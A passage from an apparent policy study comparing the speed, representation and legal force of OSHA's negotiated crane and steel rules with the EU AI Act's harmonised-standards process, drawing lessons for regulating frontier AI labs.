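OSHA's *Safety Standards for Cranes and Derricks* lists 23 members of the negotiating committee. Fifteen came from businesses that make, supply, rent or use cranes, and four from unions. OSHA, power line owners, insurers and trainers had one each. After asking for comments on a draft list, OSHA added three people, all from companies, including one from a billboard firm. Two members worked for firms named Buckner that shared a post office box. Such an imbalance would matter a great deal under majority voting, but less when a few members can block the text.

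The committee met almost monthly and reached agreement on 9 July 2004, well within its 18-month limit. Among other things, it agreed that crane operators should have to prove their competence, usually by passing an independent test.

Then almost nothing happened in public for four years. Crane Hot Line's *Status of Proposed Cranes and Derricks Safety Standard Reviewed* (2005) describes a meeting in December 2005 at which a union member of the committee asked about the reason for the delay. An OSHA director replied that his staff were stretched and that a court had ordered the agency to deal with hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen found in some metalwork. The proposal still needed work by the agency's lawyers and possibly a review by small businesses. OSHA published it in October 2008 and the final rule in August 2010.

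People probably died because of the delay. The director estimated that the rule could prevent 30 to 50 of the roughly 75 crane deaths each year. OSHA's 2010 estimate was 22 a year. If the lower estimate is right, the rule would have prevented more than 90 deaths during the 51 months between agreement and proposal.

The rule on crane operators took even longer. OSHA read it as requiring certification for a crane's lifting capacity as well as its type, but the bodies that had certified most operators tested only by type. Many in the industry also doubted that a certificate showed someone could handle a particular machine. OSHA moved the deadline from 2014 to 2017 and then to 2018, when it dropped the capacity requirement and told employers to evaluate operators themselves. The committee had agreed that operators needed a certificate but had not made clear enough what it had to cover.

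### Where the time went

GAO examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took from 15 months to 19 years, with an average of 93 months. The table compares that average with the time the two negotiated rules took, in months.

| Stage | Steel erection | Cranes | Average of 58 standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to start of talks | 18 | 12 | – |
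| Talks | 18 | 12 | – |
| Agreed text to published proposal | 32 | 51 | – |
| All work before the proposal | 68 | 75 | 54 |
| Proposal to final rule | 29 | 22 | 39 |
| Total | 97 | 97 | 93 |

The two negotiated rules were no faster than average overall. GAO counts from the first public sign of work, which for the steel rule came by 1988, so its count for that rule would exceed 97 months. Once OSHA had published a proposal, however, the two rules moved faster than average, by 10 and 17 months. That fits Harter's argument that bargaining settles disputes that would otherwise come up later, though two rules are too few to prove it.

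The average time for ordinary rulemaking also makes the process look faster than it is, because it leaves out rules that were never issued. OSHA had worked on a steel erection rule for eight years without publishing a proposal, and without a negotiation it might have continued to fail.

An earlier OSHA committee had a similar outcome to the crane case. In the 1980s, the committee took ten months to agree on limits for methylenedianiline, an industrial chemical, and nobody sued over the result. But OSHA did not issue the final standards until 1992, about five years after the committee finished.

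### Coglianese against Harter

By the mid-1990s, supporters were telling Congress and the White House that negotiation saved time and prevented lawsuits. Cary Coglianese, then at Harvard, checked these claims against all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed since 1983. He looked most closely at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the procedure most often.

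Coglianese found that the EPA's negotiated rules took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 for a general sample of its rules. Six of the agency's 12 negotiated rules ended up in court, compared with 26% of EPA rules overall and 35% of significant ones. He thought negotiation could create new disputes, such as over who gets a seat at the negotiations or whether the agency has kept its word.

Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had counted the wrong things. Some of the rules he counted did not come from a consensus. For example, the EPA wrote a rule on pesticide exposure itself after farmworkers' representatives walked out of the talks. Coglianese also included time after a committee had finished, when the agency was attending to other business. By Harter's count, negotiated rules took about a third less time than ordinary ones. He added that many of the lawsuits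 concerned points the committee had not resolved or changes the agency made later, and that the parties often dropped or settled the suits.

Harter was not a neutral judge. He had chaired the steel committee, and FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* describes him as widely recognised as the "principal architect" of the 1990 Act. But his objection about how the time is measured has some force. The steel committee took 36 months to produce a text and the cranes committee took 24, while each rule took 97 months to become final.

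Coglianese's count is fairer for an agency choosing between procedures. In his reply, *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) rightly defended counting the failures, since an agency cannot know beforehand which committees will collapse. Workers also get no protection until a rule takes effect, so that is the date that matters to them. Harter's count is better for finding out what caused the delay. Neither count corrects for the fact that agencies choose which rules to negotiate. The 1990 Act directs them to pick subjects on which agreement looks likely, so negotiated rules should have been quicker than average even if the procedure had no effect.

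The lawsuit figures are weaker evidence than either man's argument suggests. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% chance of a challenge as other significant EPA rules, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about one time in five by chance. The record therefore refutes the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits, but it doesn't show that negotiation causes them.

The construction rules suggest that groups without a seat on the committee are the ones likely to sue, since an agreement discourages only the people who made it from suing. The joist makers had no seat on the steel committee. Railway companies had none on the crane committee, and they challenged the crane rule in 2010 and later won exemptions.

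*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) draws on interviews with 101 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules and 51 in six ordinary ones. People who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. They also reported spending more time and money, which was hardest on small groups.

This is a closer comparison than one with all EPA rules, but it measures opinions. People who spent a year on a committee may want to believe it was worthwhile, and a rule can satisfy every committee member while protecting outsiders badly. Satisfaction also depends on when people are interviewed, and the steel committee's members would have given very different answers in July 1997 and December 1999.

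### What a veto does, and how to weaken it

When every member must agree, any one of them can block a text. How much power this gives each member depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose five members are choosing the height at which fall protection becomes compulsory. They prefer 6, 10, 15, 20 and 25 feet, and each favors figures closer to its own. If they can't agree, the existing limit of 30 feet stays.

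The member who wants 25 feet will reject any figure below 20 feet, because 30 is closer to what it wants. So the five can agree only on a figure between 20 and 30, although four of them would like 20 or less. The table shows how the possible agreements change with a different fallback or voting rule.

| If the talks fail | All five must agree | Any four can agree |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit of 30 feet stays | 20 to 30 feet | 10 to 30 feet |
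| The agency imposes 15 feet | 15 feet only | 15 feet only |
| The agency imposes 6 feet | 6 feet only | 6 to 14 feet |

An agency's fallback draft shifts bargaining power from members who prefer the old rule to members who prefer the draft. If the agency would impose 6 feet, the member who wants 6 feet has no reason to accept anything else. A draft in the middle leaves nothing to negotiate, since any change would make some member worse off. The agency can encourage talks by preparing a cruder draft that all the members would want to improve.

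Real committees can also break a deadlock by bringing in other issues, as the steel committee did when it traded a higher limit for stronger columns. The example leaves out such trades because it involves only a single number.

Supermajority voting removes the veto of a lone objector. The crane committee aimed for unanimity, but its ground rules let a text pass with up to two dissenters, provided OSHA was not one of them. The four union members could therefore block a text together, but the sole representatives of the insurers and the power line owners could not block one alone. Under the same rule, three labs on an AI committee could jointly veto a text, while a single independent scientist could not. The number of seats each interest holds would then matter much more than under unanimity.

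A deadline for the talks helps only if missing it hurts the party that is stalling. OSHA said it would shut down the steel committee if its members had not agreed after 12 months, but let it run for 18. The threat was also weak, because OSHA would have had to go back to writing a rule it had failed to publish since 1984. A party that liked the old rule would have been satisfied if the talks ended without agreement.

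Neither committee's agreement came with a deadline for OSHA to act, though a deadline might have helped most at that stage. Nine of the standards GAO examined had time limits set by Congress or a court, and those took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The time limits don't explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine. Deadlines can also delay other rules. The court order on chromium was one reason the crane rule had to wait, and an agency with a deadline for every rule and no extra staff would be no better off.

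### After the agreement

Bargaining took less than a fifth of the total time in the steel case and about an eighth in the crane case. After the committees agreed on a text, the final rules took another 61 and 73 months, respectively. Parties with sharply opposed interests can evidently agree on detailed safety rules in about a year, at least when they know the hazards well and all want a new rule.

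The whole process would be far too slow for frontier labs. A rule that took 97 months and came out in December 2026 would have started in November 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2. The committees writing standards for the EU's AI Act have also run late. Even 12 months of talks may be too long for a rule about a particular model, but could suit a rule about who may inspect a lab or what the lab must disclose.

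The wait after an agreement postpones its benefits and gives the signatories time to reopen the terms, as some did over floors and studs. A legislature could shorten the wait by having an agreed text take effect on a fixed date unless the agency publishes its reasons for objecting.

But the slow stages are also when outsiders can be heard. The large labs and their critics might readily agree on a rule that mostly burdens developers of small open models, which could put those developers in the same position as the joist makers. If the agreed text took effect automatically, they would need either a seat in the negotiation from the start or a quick way to object.

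## Consensus standards for the EU AI Act

The American construction committees agreed on their texts and then waited years for OSHA, which had no deadline. The European Commission, by contrast, gave the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that date and then a second one. In July 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that depended on the standards.

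The standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, help run power grids or assist the police, but not the general-purpose models that frontier labs develop. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for those models, according to *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The committee's record therefore shows how the method performs on AI, but the committee has not yet produced a rule for a frontier lab's models.

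### From request to published standard

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for harmonised standards in ten areas, including risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They could have refused the request. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, firms that follow it are presumed to conform with the law.

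Experts appointed by the national bodies write the drafts in working groups. Commission officials attend, explain the law and comment on the text, but they cannot vote and do not draft. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had seven such observers. A year earlier, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts together and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted with one another.

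The first standard to complete the whole procedure was EN 18286, on quality management, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, documents and maintains a product. An international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, had existed since 2023 and might have saved the committee some work. The Commission rejected it for this purpose because it differed fundamentally from the Act on the meaning of risk and the purpose of a management system.

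CEN sent the draft of EN 18286 to its members in October 2025 for the public enquiry, the stage at which anyone may comment through a national standards body. The national bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh's catalogue entry. CEN and CENELEC adopted the text on 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of that month. The standard had no legal effect until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission would then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

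The standard took almost 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation. The European procedure looks quick next to OSHA's two negotiated rules, which took 97 months each. But in October 2026, all the other standards the Commission requested were still in development.

### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
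| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| June 2025 | The Commission issues a revised request, due on 31 August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC let a small group finish six late drafts |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk duties; CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

The European Commission's revised request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), attributes the new deadline to the complexity and novelty of the subject, yet it gave the committee only ten more weeks. The request stays valid until 28 February 2027, but that date is not a deadline for the standards.

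CEN and CENELEC suffered no penalty for missing either date. The Commission's main threat is to write its own rules, called common specifications, where standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. In the meantime, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. An agency's own draft puts pressure on negotiators only if they expect the agency to use it, and the Commission had said that it probably wouldn't.

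In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the six most delayed drafts by handing them to a small group of experts. Other experts on the committee protested. A small group can settle wording faster, but everyone else loses their say when the text is easiest to change and can only comment on a completed draft at the public enquiry. The move damaged trust within the committee, and a year later none of the six drafts had become a published standard. This doesn't prove that the approach failed, since the drafts might have taken even longer without it.

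The EU then changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they signed it on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Those duties, which cover uses such as hiring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

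The postponement is awkward for anyone who wants to copy this arrangement. Companies that disliked the high-risk duties gained 16 months because a committee that includes companies had not finished its work. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, and many firms wanted the standards early to avoid guessing how to comply. But everyone in the next negotiation will know that the EU moved the date when the standards weren't ready.

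### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, counted 143 members of JTC 21, classed 55% of them as working for companies or consultancies, and concluded that large technology firms dominate the committee. The Commission responded with a survey that a JTC 21 task group began in March 2025, after the campaigners published their count. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

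Both figures can be right, perhaps because they count "independent" consultants differently. A consultant may have no employer but still earn a living from AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% comes to about 79 people on the company side, which leaves 64 others. If eight of the 79 were self-employed consultants who described themselves as independent, counting them with the others would reduce the company side to 71 and raise the rest to 72, a majority.

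Response rates could have the same effect. Suppose half of the 79 answered the questionnaire and three-quarters of the other 64 did, perhaps because people who care about inclusiveness are more willing to answer questions about it. The group of 64 would supply about 55% of the answers. The survey also covered the working groups, whose membership may differ from the list that Corporate Europe Observatory used.

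Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official statistics on whom the members represent. Its request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on how they secured appropriate representation, but the lack of statistics undermines this safeguard because the Commission has little to check the report against.

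A headcount would be an imperfect measure of influence. National standards bodies hold the formal vote, so a company can also exert influence through the committees that decide each country's position.

### Paid critics without a vote

EU law recognises four organisations that represent weaker interests in standard-setting, and the EU pays part of their costs. The sums below are annual averages for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

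| Organisation | Interest | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

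These organisations have more than a token presence. The small-business group runs the working group that produced the only finished standard, and the Commission consults all four before issuing a request. This is a large improvement on the ACGIH committee, which only occasionally tried to include a union hygienist.

They do not vote on the final text, however, and their funding is limited. The unions' €366,000 has to cover work on every European standard that affects workers, from ladders to software. A 2025 Commission evaluation found that EU funding offset most of the four groups' costs, but that they still struggled with the length of the process, the expense of taking part, the governance of the standards bodies and a shortage of people who understand standardisation. The groups considered uneven participation at national level a further handicap, which makes sense because the national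 bodies hold the votes.

Delay therefore hurts some participants more than others. A large company can keep an expert on a committee for five years, while a consumer group with a fixed grant has to drop other work to do the same. A faster procedure could help the weaker groups if it cuts idle months rather than the meetings they attend.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions, so the case (1974/2025/MIK) concerned the Commission's supervision of CEN and CENELEC. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September with 13 questions, listed in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures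 transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of members and their employers.

Much of the dispute was about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The Commission argued that this applies only once it has cited a standard, because a draft has no legal effect. It said it therefore had to refuse to release drafts and minutes, since disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, pointed out that the court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, called for a meeting on the Commission's legal means of demanding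 more openness.

The complainants had also proposed adopting the rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good reason not to adopt the conflict-of-interest rule, but it has no bearing on whether to publish the experts' affiliations. On publication, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Their members sell standards, and a list of the experts' employers would hardly reduce sales.

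A better argument for secrecy is that people speak more frankly when nobody will quote them. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who else attended, or those people's employers, without consent. Yet OSHA's steel and crane committees met in public, with every member's employer on record, and both reached agreement. The Hydrolevel case also shows the harm that can result when readers of an official-looking answer do not know who wrote the question.

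Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later.

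The decision clears the Commission of neglecting its duties. It does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, which was not the question under review. The Commission is free to ignore the suggestions.

### How far AI moves while a committee drafts

A measure of AI capability that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months. METR tracks one such measure, the time a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes with 50% success. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at a little over four months for models released since 2023. Its earlier estimate for the period since 2019 was about seven months.

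| Time spent drafting | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold | 8-fold |
| 4 years | 4,096-fold | 116-fold | 16-fold |
| 6 years | 262,144-fold | about 1,250-fold | 64-fold |

At the four-month doubling rate, if a model could handle a one-hour task when a three-year drafting process began, its successor would be able to handle a 512-hour task when the process ended, which is about three months of full-time work for a person. The table includes a six-year row because the Commission estimates that Europe now takes six years on average to develop a standard.

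These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a model that can work 512 times longer is not 512 times as dangerous, and much of a safety standard has little to do with capability. EN 18286 requires companies to document what they build and control changes to it, which would also make sense for a far stronger system. A cybersecurity test becomes outdated much faster. A hacking exercise that only the most dangerous model can solve when drafting starts may be solvable by every model by the time of the vote. The table's columns for longer periods may also be too smooth, since the trend need not continue.

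High-risk systems are easier to write standards for than frontier models. A tool for ranking job applications does roughly the same job from year to year, even if the model inside it improves. A frontier lab's product is the model's capability, which keeps changing, so a standard written for labs would go out of date sooner than anything JTC 21 is drafting.

The evidence behind a standard also ages while the standard is in force. If a standard takes a year to write and then applies for two years, its evidence will be three years old by the end, which means a 512-fold change at the four-month doubling rate. To keep the change to 64-fold, drafting and use together could last no more than two years, for instance six months of drafting and 18 months in force.

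### Ways to write and revise faster

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications, and let firms use interim documents while a full standard is being prepared. Other standards organisations could help where the need is urgent or highly specialised. The Commission expects these changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it may come too late for most of JTC 21's drafts.

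In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and says that the current system has adapted too little to fast-moving technology. The consumer group ANEC is more wary, and says in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that speed must not come at the expense of inclusiveness or transparency. Saving two years would be a real achievement for many products, but four years is still far too slow for frontier models.

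A more promising idea is to write the goals into a stable text and put the tests in an annex that a committee can change quickly. The main text might require a lab to show that outsiders cannot steal its model, and the annex would list the attacks the lab must withstand this year. Europe has divided its rules in roughly this way since 1985, when it began tending to put essential requirements into legislation and leave the technical details to standards. The AI Act was finished in 2024, but the standards that were to supply its technical details ran late.

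A standard would need tests as well as goals, because an inspector needs something to measure. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. Most of what a lab would want to weaken would therefore be in the annex, and a quick procedure for changing the annex would attract the same protests as the small drafting group of October 2025. One compromise would be to let a small panel tighten the annex within weeks but require the full committee to approve any loosening. The labs would object that the panel could impose an expensive, useless test, so they would need a quick appeal to somebody outside the panel.

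Standing committees save less time than one might expect. JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when the Commission's request arrived, so it avoided the 12 to 18 months that OSHA needed to assemble each of its committees, but it still ran late. A standing committee would probably help more with revisions, because its members already know the text and one another. But it favours organisations that can pay for a seat indefinitely, and its members may come to share an outlook.

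Expiry dates would force a committee to return to a text it might otherwise leave alone. As in any negotiation, their effect depends on what happens if the parties don't agree. If the old standard lapses, a lab that finds it burdensome can just wait. A default that both sides dislike, perhaps a crude limit on how widely a lab may deploy a new model, would give both a reason to finish on time. The EU had a similar default in July 2026, when the high-risk duties were weeks from applying without the standards that firms needed to meet them, but it postponed the duties.

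## How an agreed text becomes binding

A standard such as EN 18286 gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it. A safety agreement between AI labs and their critics would need a similar step, because on its own it would bind at most the labs that signed. Governments and courts can make an agreed text binding in several ways, which differ in whom they bind and who can change the text afterwards.

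### Extending an agreement to firms that did not sign

In Norway, *The General Application Act* (1993) allows a public body, the Tariff Board, to apply a collective agreement to a whole industry, including employers that never signed it. A large union or employers' organisation that is party to a nationwide agreement submits a claim to the board, with evidence that foreign employees work, or may work, on worse terms than the agreement provides. The board can also act without a claim if the public interest requires it. Three of its five permanent members represent neither employers nor employees.

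The extended terms become legal minimums for everyone who does that kind of work in Norway, whichever country's law governs their contracts. Employers who ignore them face fines, and a contractor must pay wages that its subcontractors fail to pay. The Act took effect in 1994, but labour inspectors could not check compliance until October 2004, according to the Norwegian government's *Regulation on general application of wage agreements*. The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Minimum wage* lists ten sectors with extended terms, the newest being car repair and servicing, added in June 2026.

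Employers and unions keep most control over the text because the board normally extends what they have agreed. If they sign a new agreement and neither side asks for a new decision within a month, the extension lapses. This keeps the terms fairly current. In construction, for example, the minimum rates rose in June 2025 and again in November 2026.

The board can extend only the pay and employment terms of individual employees. Those terms include some safety items, such as protective footwear, but would not include a rule about what a lab must test before releasing a model. A government would need a new statute to use this route for AI. That statute could still copy the board's neutral majority and the requirement to show that outsiders fall below the agreed terms.

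Sweden does not extend agreements by law, and its unions rely on the threat of strikes instead. Fransson and Kjellberg report in *Collective bargaining and minimum wage regime in Sweden (2026)* that 2,000 to 4,000 firms outside the employers' associations sign agreements directly with a union each year. Only two to ten new agreements a year result from industrial action. According to Kjellberg, collective agreements covered 82% of private-sector employees in Sweden in 2021 and 47% in Norway. Sweden's coverage shows that agreements can cover most employees without extension if both sides are well organised. The comparison doesn't show that extension lowers coverage, because Norway mostly uses it where unions are weak.

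The Swedish method works less well in information and communication, the sector closest to AI labs, where agreements cover only 55% of employees. A strike to make Tesla sign an agreement began in October 2023 and was still going in 2025, so a rich foreign company can evidently hold out for years.

Another weakness of keeping the state out of wage-setting was that it left Sweden's unions with less power over foreign firms. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Swedish union that had stopped a Latvian construction company from finishing a job in Sweden because the company would not pay Swedish wages, as JURIST's *Europe court limits collective rights of trade unions* (2007) reported. The court cited a directive that requires firms posting workers abroad to respect local terms if these are set by legislation or by agreements that the state has declared universally applicable. Norway's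 extended agreements qualify, but Sweden has no such agreements.

### Copying a standard into law

The 1970 law that created OSHA gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and national consensus standards without hearings or public comment. OSHA adopted about 425 exposure limits in 1971. Only about 25 of them were consensus standards, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014). The others came from rules for government contractors, which the Department of Labor had based on ACGIH's 1968 list.

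Congress expected OSHA to keep improving the limits, but it allowed the quick procedure only for those first two years. To change a limit now, OSHA must show that the existing level poses a significant risk, that the new level would substantially reduce that risk, and that the affected industries have the technology to comply and can afford to do so.

In 1988 OSHA tried to update its exposure limits all at once, again using ACGIH's list as a guide. It issued a final rule only seven months after the proposal, lowering 212 limits and setting 164 new ones. OSHA surveyed 5,700 firms, discussed more than 2,000 studies and estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year. Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had put too many substances into one rule and allowed too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main American union confederation, sued because it thought several limits were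 too weak. Together they challenged only 23 of the rule's 428 limits.

In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the whole rule. The judges accepted that OSHA may regulate many substances at once but held that each limit must rest on its own evidence (*American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, Justia). In March 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits (NOAA, *Introduction to Occupational Health*). The agency later chose 60 priority substances, narrowed the list to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years and changed none of the limits. OSHA now describes many of its limits as "outdated and inadequate" and suggests that employers consider stricter ones, which it cannot enforce.

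If OSHA's estimate of 683 deaths a year had been accurate and remained so, the ruling would have led to about 23,000 deaths by now. The real figure is probably lower, because exposure to some of the substances has fallen and many large companies apply stricter limits of their own. The court also objected that OSHA had not shown how large the risks were.

Few people defended the old limits as good science. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supported an update in 2011. The limits stayed because Congress had made them easy to adopt and hard to replace. An AI statute that copied today's model evaluations into law could have the same fault, and its tests would be out of date within months. An agency that had to prove a "significant risk" before each revision would struggle even more than OSHA, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk from a frontier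 model.

Congress could instead require labs to follow whatever edition of a standard is current. The rule would then stay up to date, but a private committee would in effect be making law. If OSHA's rules had worked this way, a company that persuaded the ACGIH committee to raise a limit would have raised the legal limit too.

In a federal system, states can also set their own standards. California enforces its own, more extensive list of exposure limits, so workers there do not depend entirely on the federal limits. A federal AI law that stopped states from legislating would remove that option.

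### A presumption in favour of firms that follow the standard

A harmonised standard in the EU is formally voluntary, and a company can meet the law by other means. It then has to prove to the authorities that it complies, so most companies have good reason to follow the standard and gain the presumption of conformity. The European Commission can reject the text that CEN and CENELEC produce, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

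For decades it was unclear whether harmonised standards were law, and if so, what kind. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) quotes the 1988 directive on construction products, which describes them as "non-mandatory texts" that private bodies draw up. James Elliott Construction had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt under a contract that required it to meet the Irish version of a European standard. According to RENFORCE Blog (2017), the rock did not meet the standard, and the building was badly damaged. The builder sued for the cost of repairs, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard.

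The Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law. National law still determines whether the standard becomes an implied term of a private contract, as EU Law Radar explains. The ruling also made the Commission responsible for monitoring the drafting in detail and for checking the final text.

Politicians soon wanted more control over texts that now counted as law. The European Parliament called for stronger accountability in July 2017 (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017, *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*). The Commission wrote new guidance for the officials who check standards and moved its citations of standards into the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. Closer checks make a bad standard less likely to be approved, but they also take time.

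The second ruling, from 2024, concerns public access to harmonised standards. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four toy safety standards. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal because the standards are part of EU law "owing to their legal effects", according to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024).

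CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) points out that the judgment left the two organisations' copyright intact. If free access cuts their members' sales of standards, someone else will have to pay for the committees' work, and if the regulated companies pay, they will gain influence over it.

The presumption also protects a company that follows a weak standard, and it doesn't help while a standard is late, as JTC 21's have been. Some of the choices also aren't technical. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, found that the people writing the AI standards were reluctant to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. They felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. The Commission has been more exact in some of its own specifications, such as those for HIV diagnostic tests,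 where it set the number of experiments and the thresholds a test must exceed.

How much risk of catastrophe to accept from a frontier model is also a political choice. A legislature could set the limit and leave the committee to design the tests, as with the Dutch ceiling on cancer risk.

### Goals in law, methods in industry standards

Some safety laws state a goal and leave the method open. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator can approve codes of practice that explain how. Ignoring a code isn't an offence in itself, but if a prosecutor shows that an employer ignored one, the employer must prove it met the legal duty another way.

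Norway regulates offshore oil in a similar way. The regulations set goals, and the regulator's guidelines name industry standards as a way to meet them. A company that follows a named standard can normally assume that it complies. A company that uses another method must document that the method meets the same goal.

The goal binds everyone in the industry, and the regulator can update its guidelines without asking parliament for a new law. This arrangement suits a field where methods change quickly. Inspectors, however, have the difficult job of judging whether an unfamiliar method is good enough. In offshore oil, they can draw on decades of accident reports.

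California's SB 53 resembles part of this arrangement. It requires a lab to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its safety framework, but lets the lab decide what level of safety to meet. Legislators could add a goal, such as securing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) against theft by criminal groups, and name a negotiated standard as one accepted way to meet it. This might work well for security, because testers can try to break in. But if the goal were to keep future models under human control, inspectors would have little basis for rejecting a lab's claim that its own method was as good as the standard, and the law would amount to self-regulation.

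### Contracts, customers and courts

A standard can become binding without new legislation if somebody makes money or legal protection depend on it. The simplest way is to write it into a contract. The builder James Elliott could sue over bad rock because its contract named a standard, and clothing brands bound themselves to factory safety rules through a contract with unions, the Bangladesh Accord. A contract binds only its signatories, and they can change the text only by agreement. Customers also need a reason to insist on a standard. A builder suffers when the rock is bad, but a business that buys access to an AI model would bear very little of the harm from a catastrophe.

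Public procurement has more force because the state is a large customer. In the United States, ACGIH's limits first became compulsory through rules for government contractors. Since 2017, according to Fransson and Kjellberg, Swedish law has required firms that win public contracts to offer, "if necessary", at least the minimum wages, hours and holidays in the relevant collective agreement. Sweden thus imposes parts of these agreements as a customer, though it will not extend them by law. A government could likewise buy AI only from labs that meet a negotiated standard, and tighten the terms with each new contract. But an agency that badly wants the strongest model may be tempted to waive those terms.

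Insurers can make cover depend on meeting a standard, as fire insurers did with electrical equipment from the 1890s. They can revise their terms every year and have a direct interest in fewer accidents. But they need a record of past losses to set a price, and none exists for AI catastrophes. A lab cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to buy cover for damage far beyond that.

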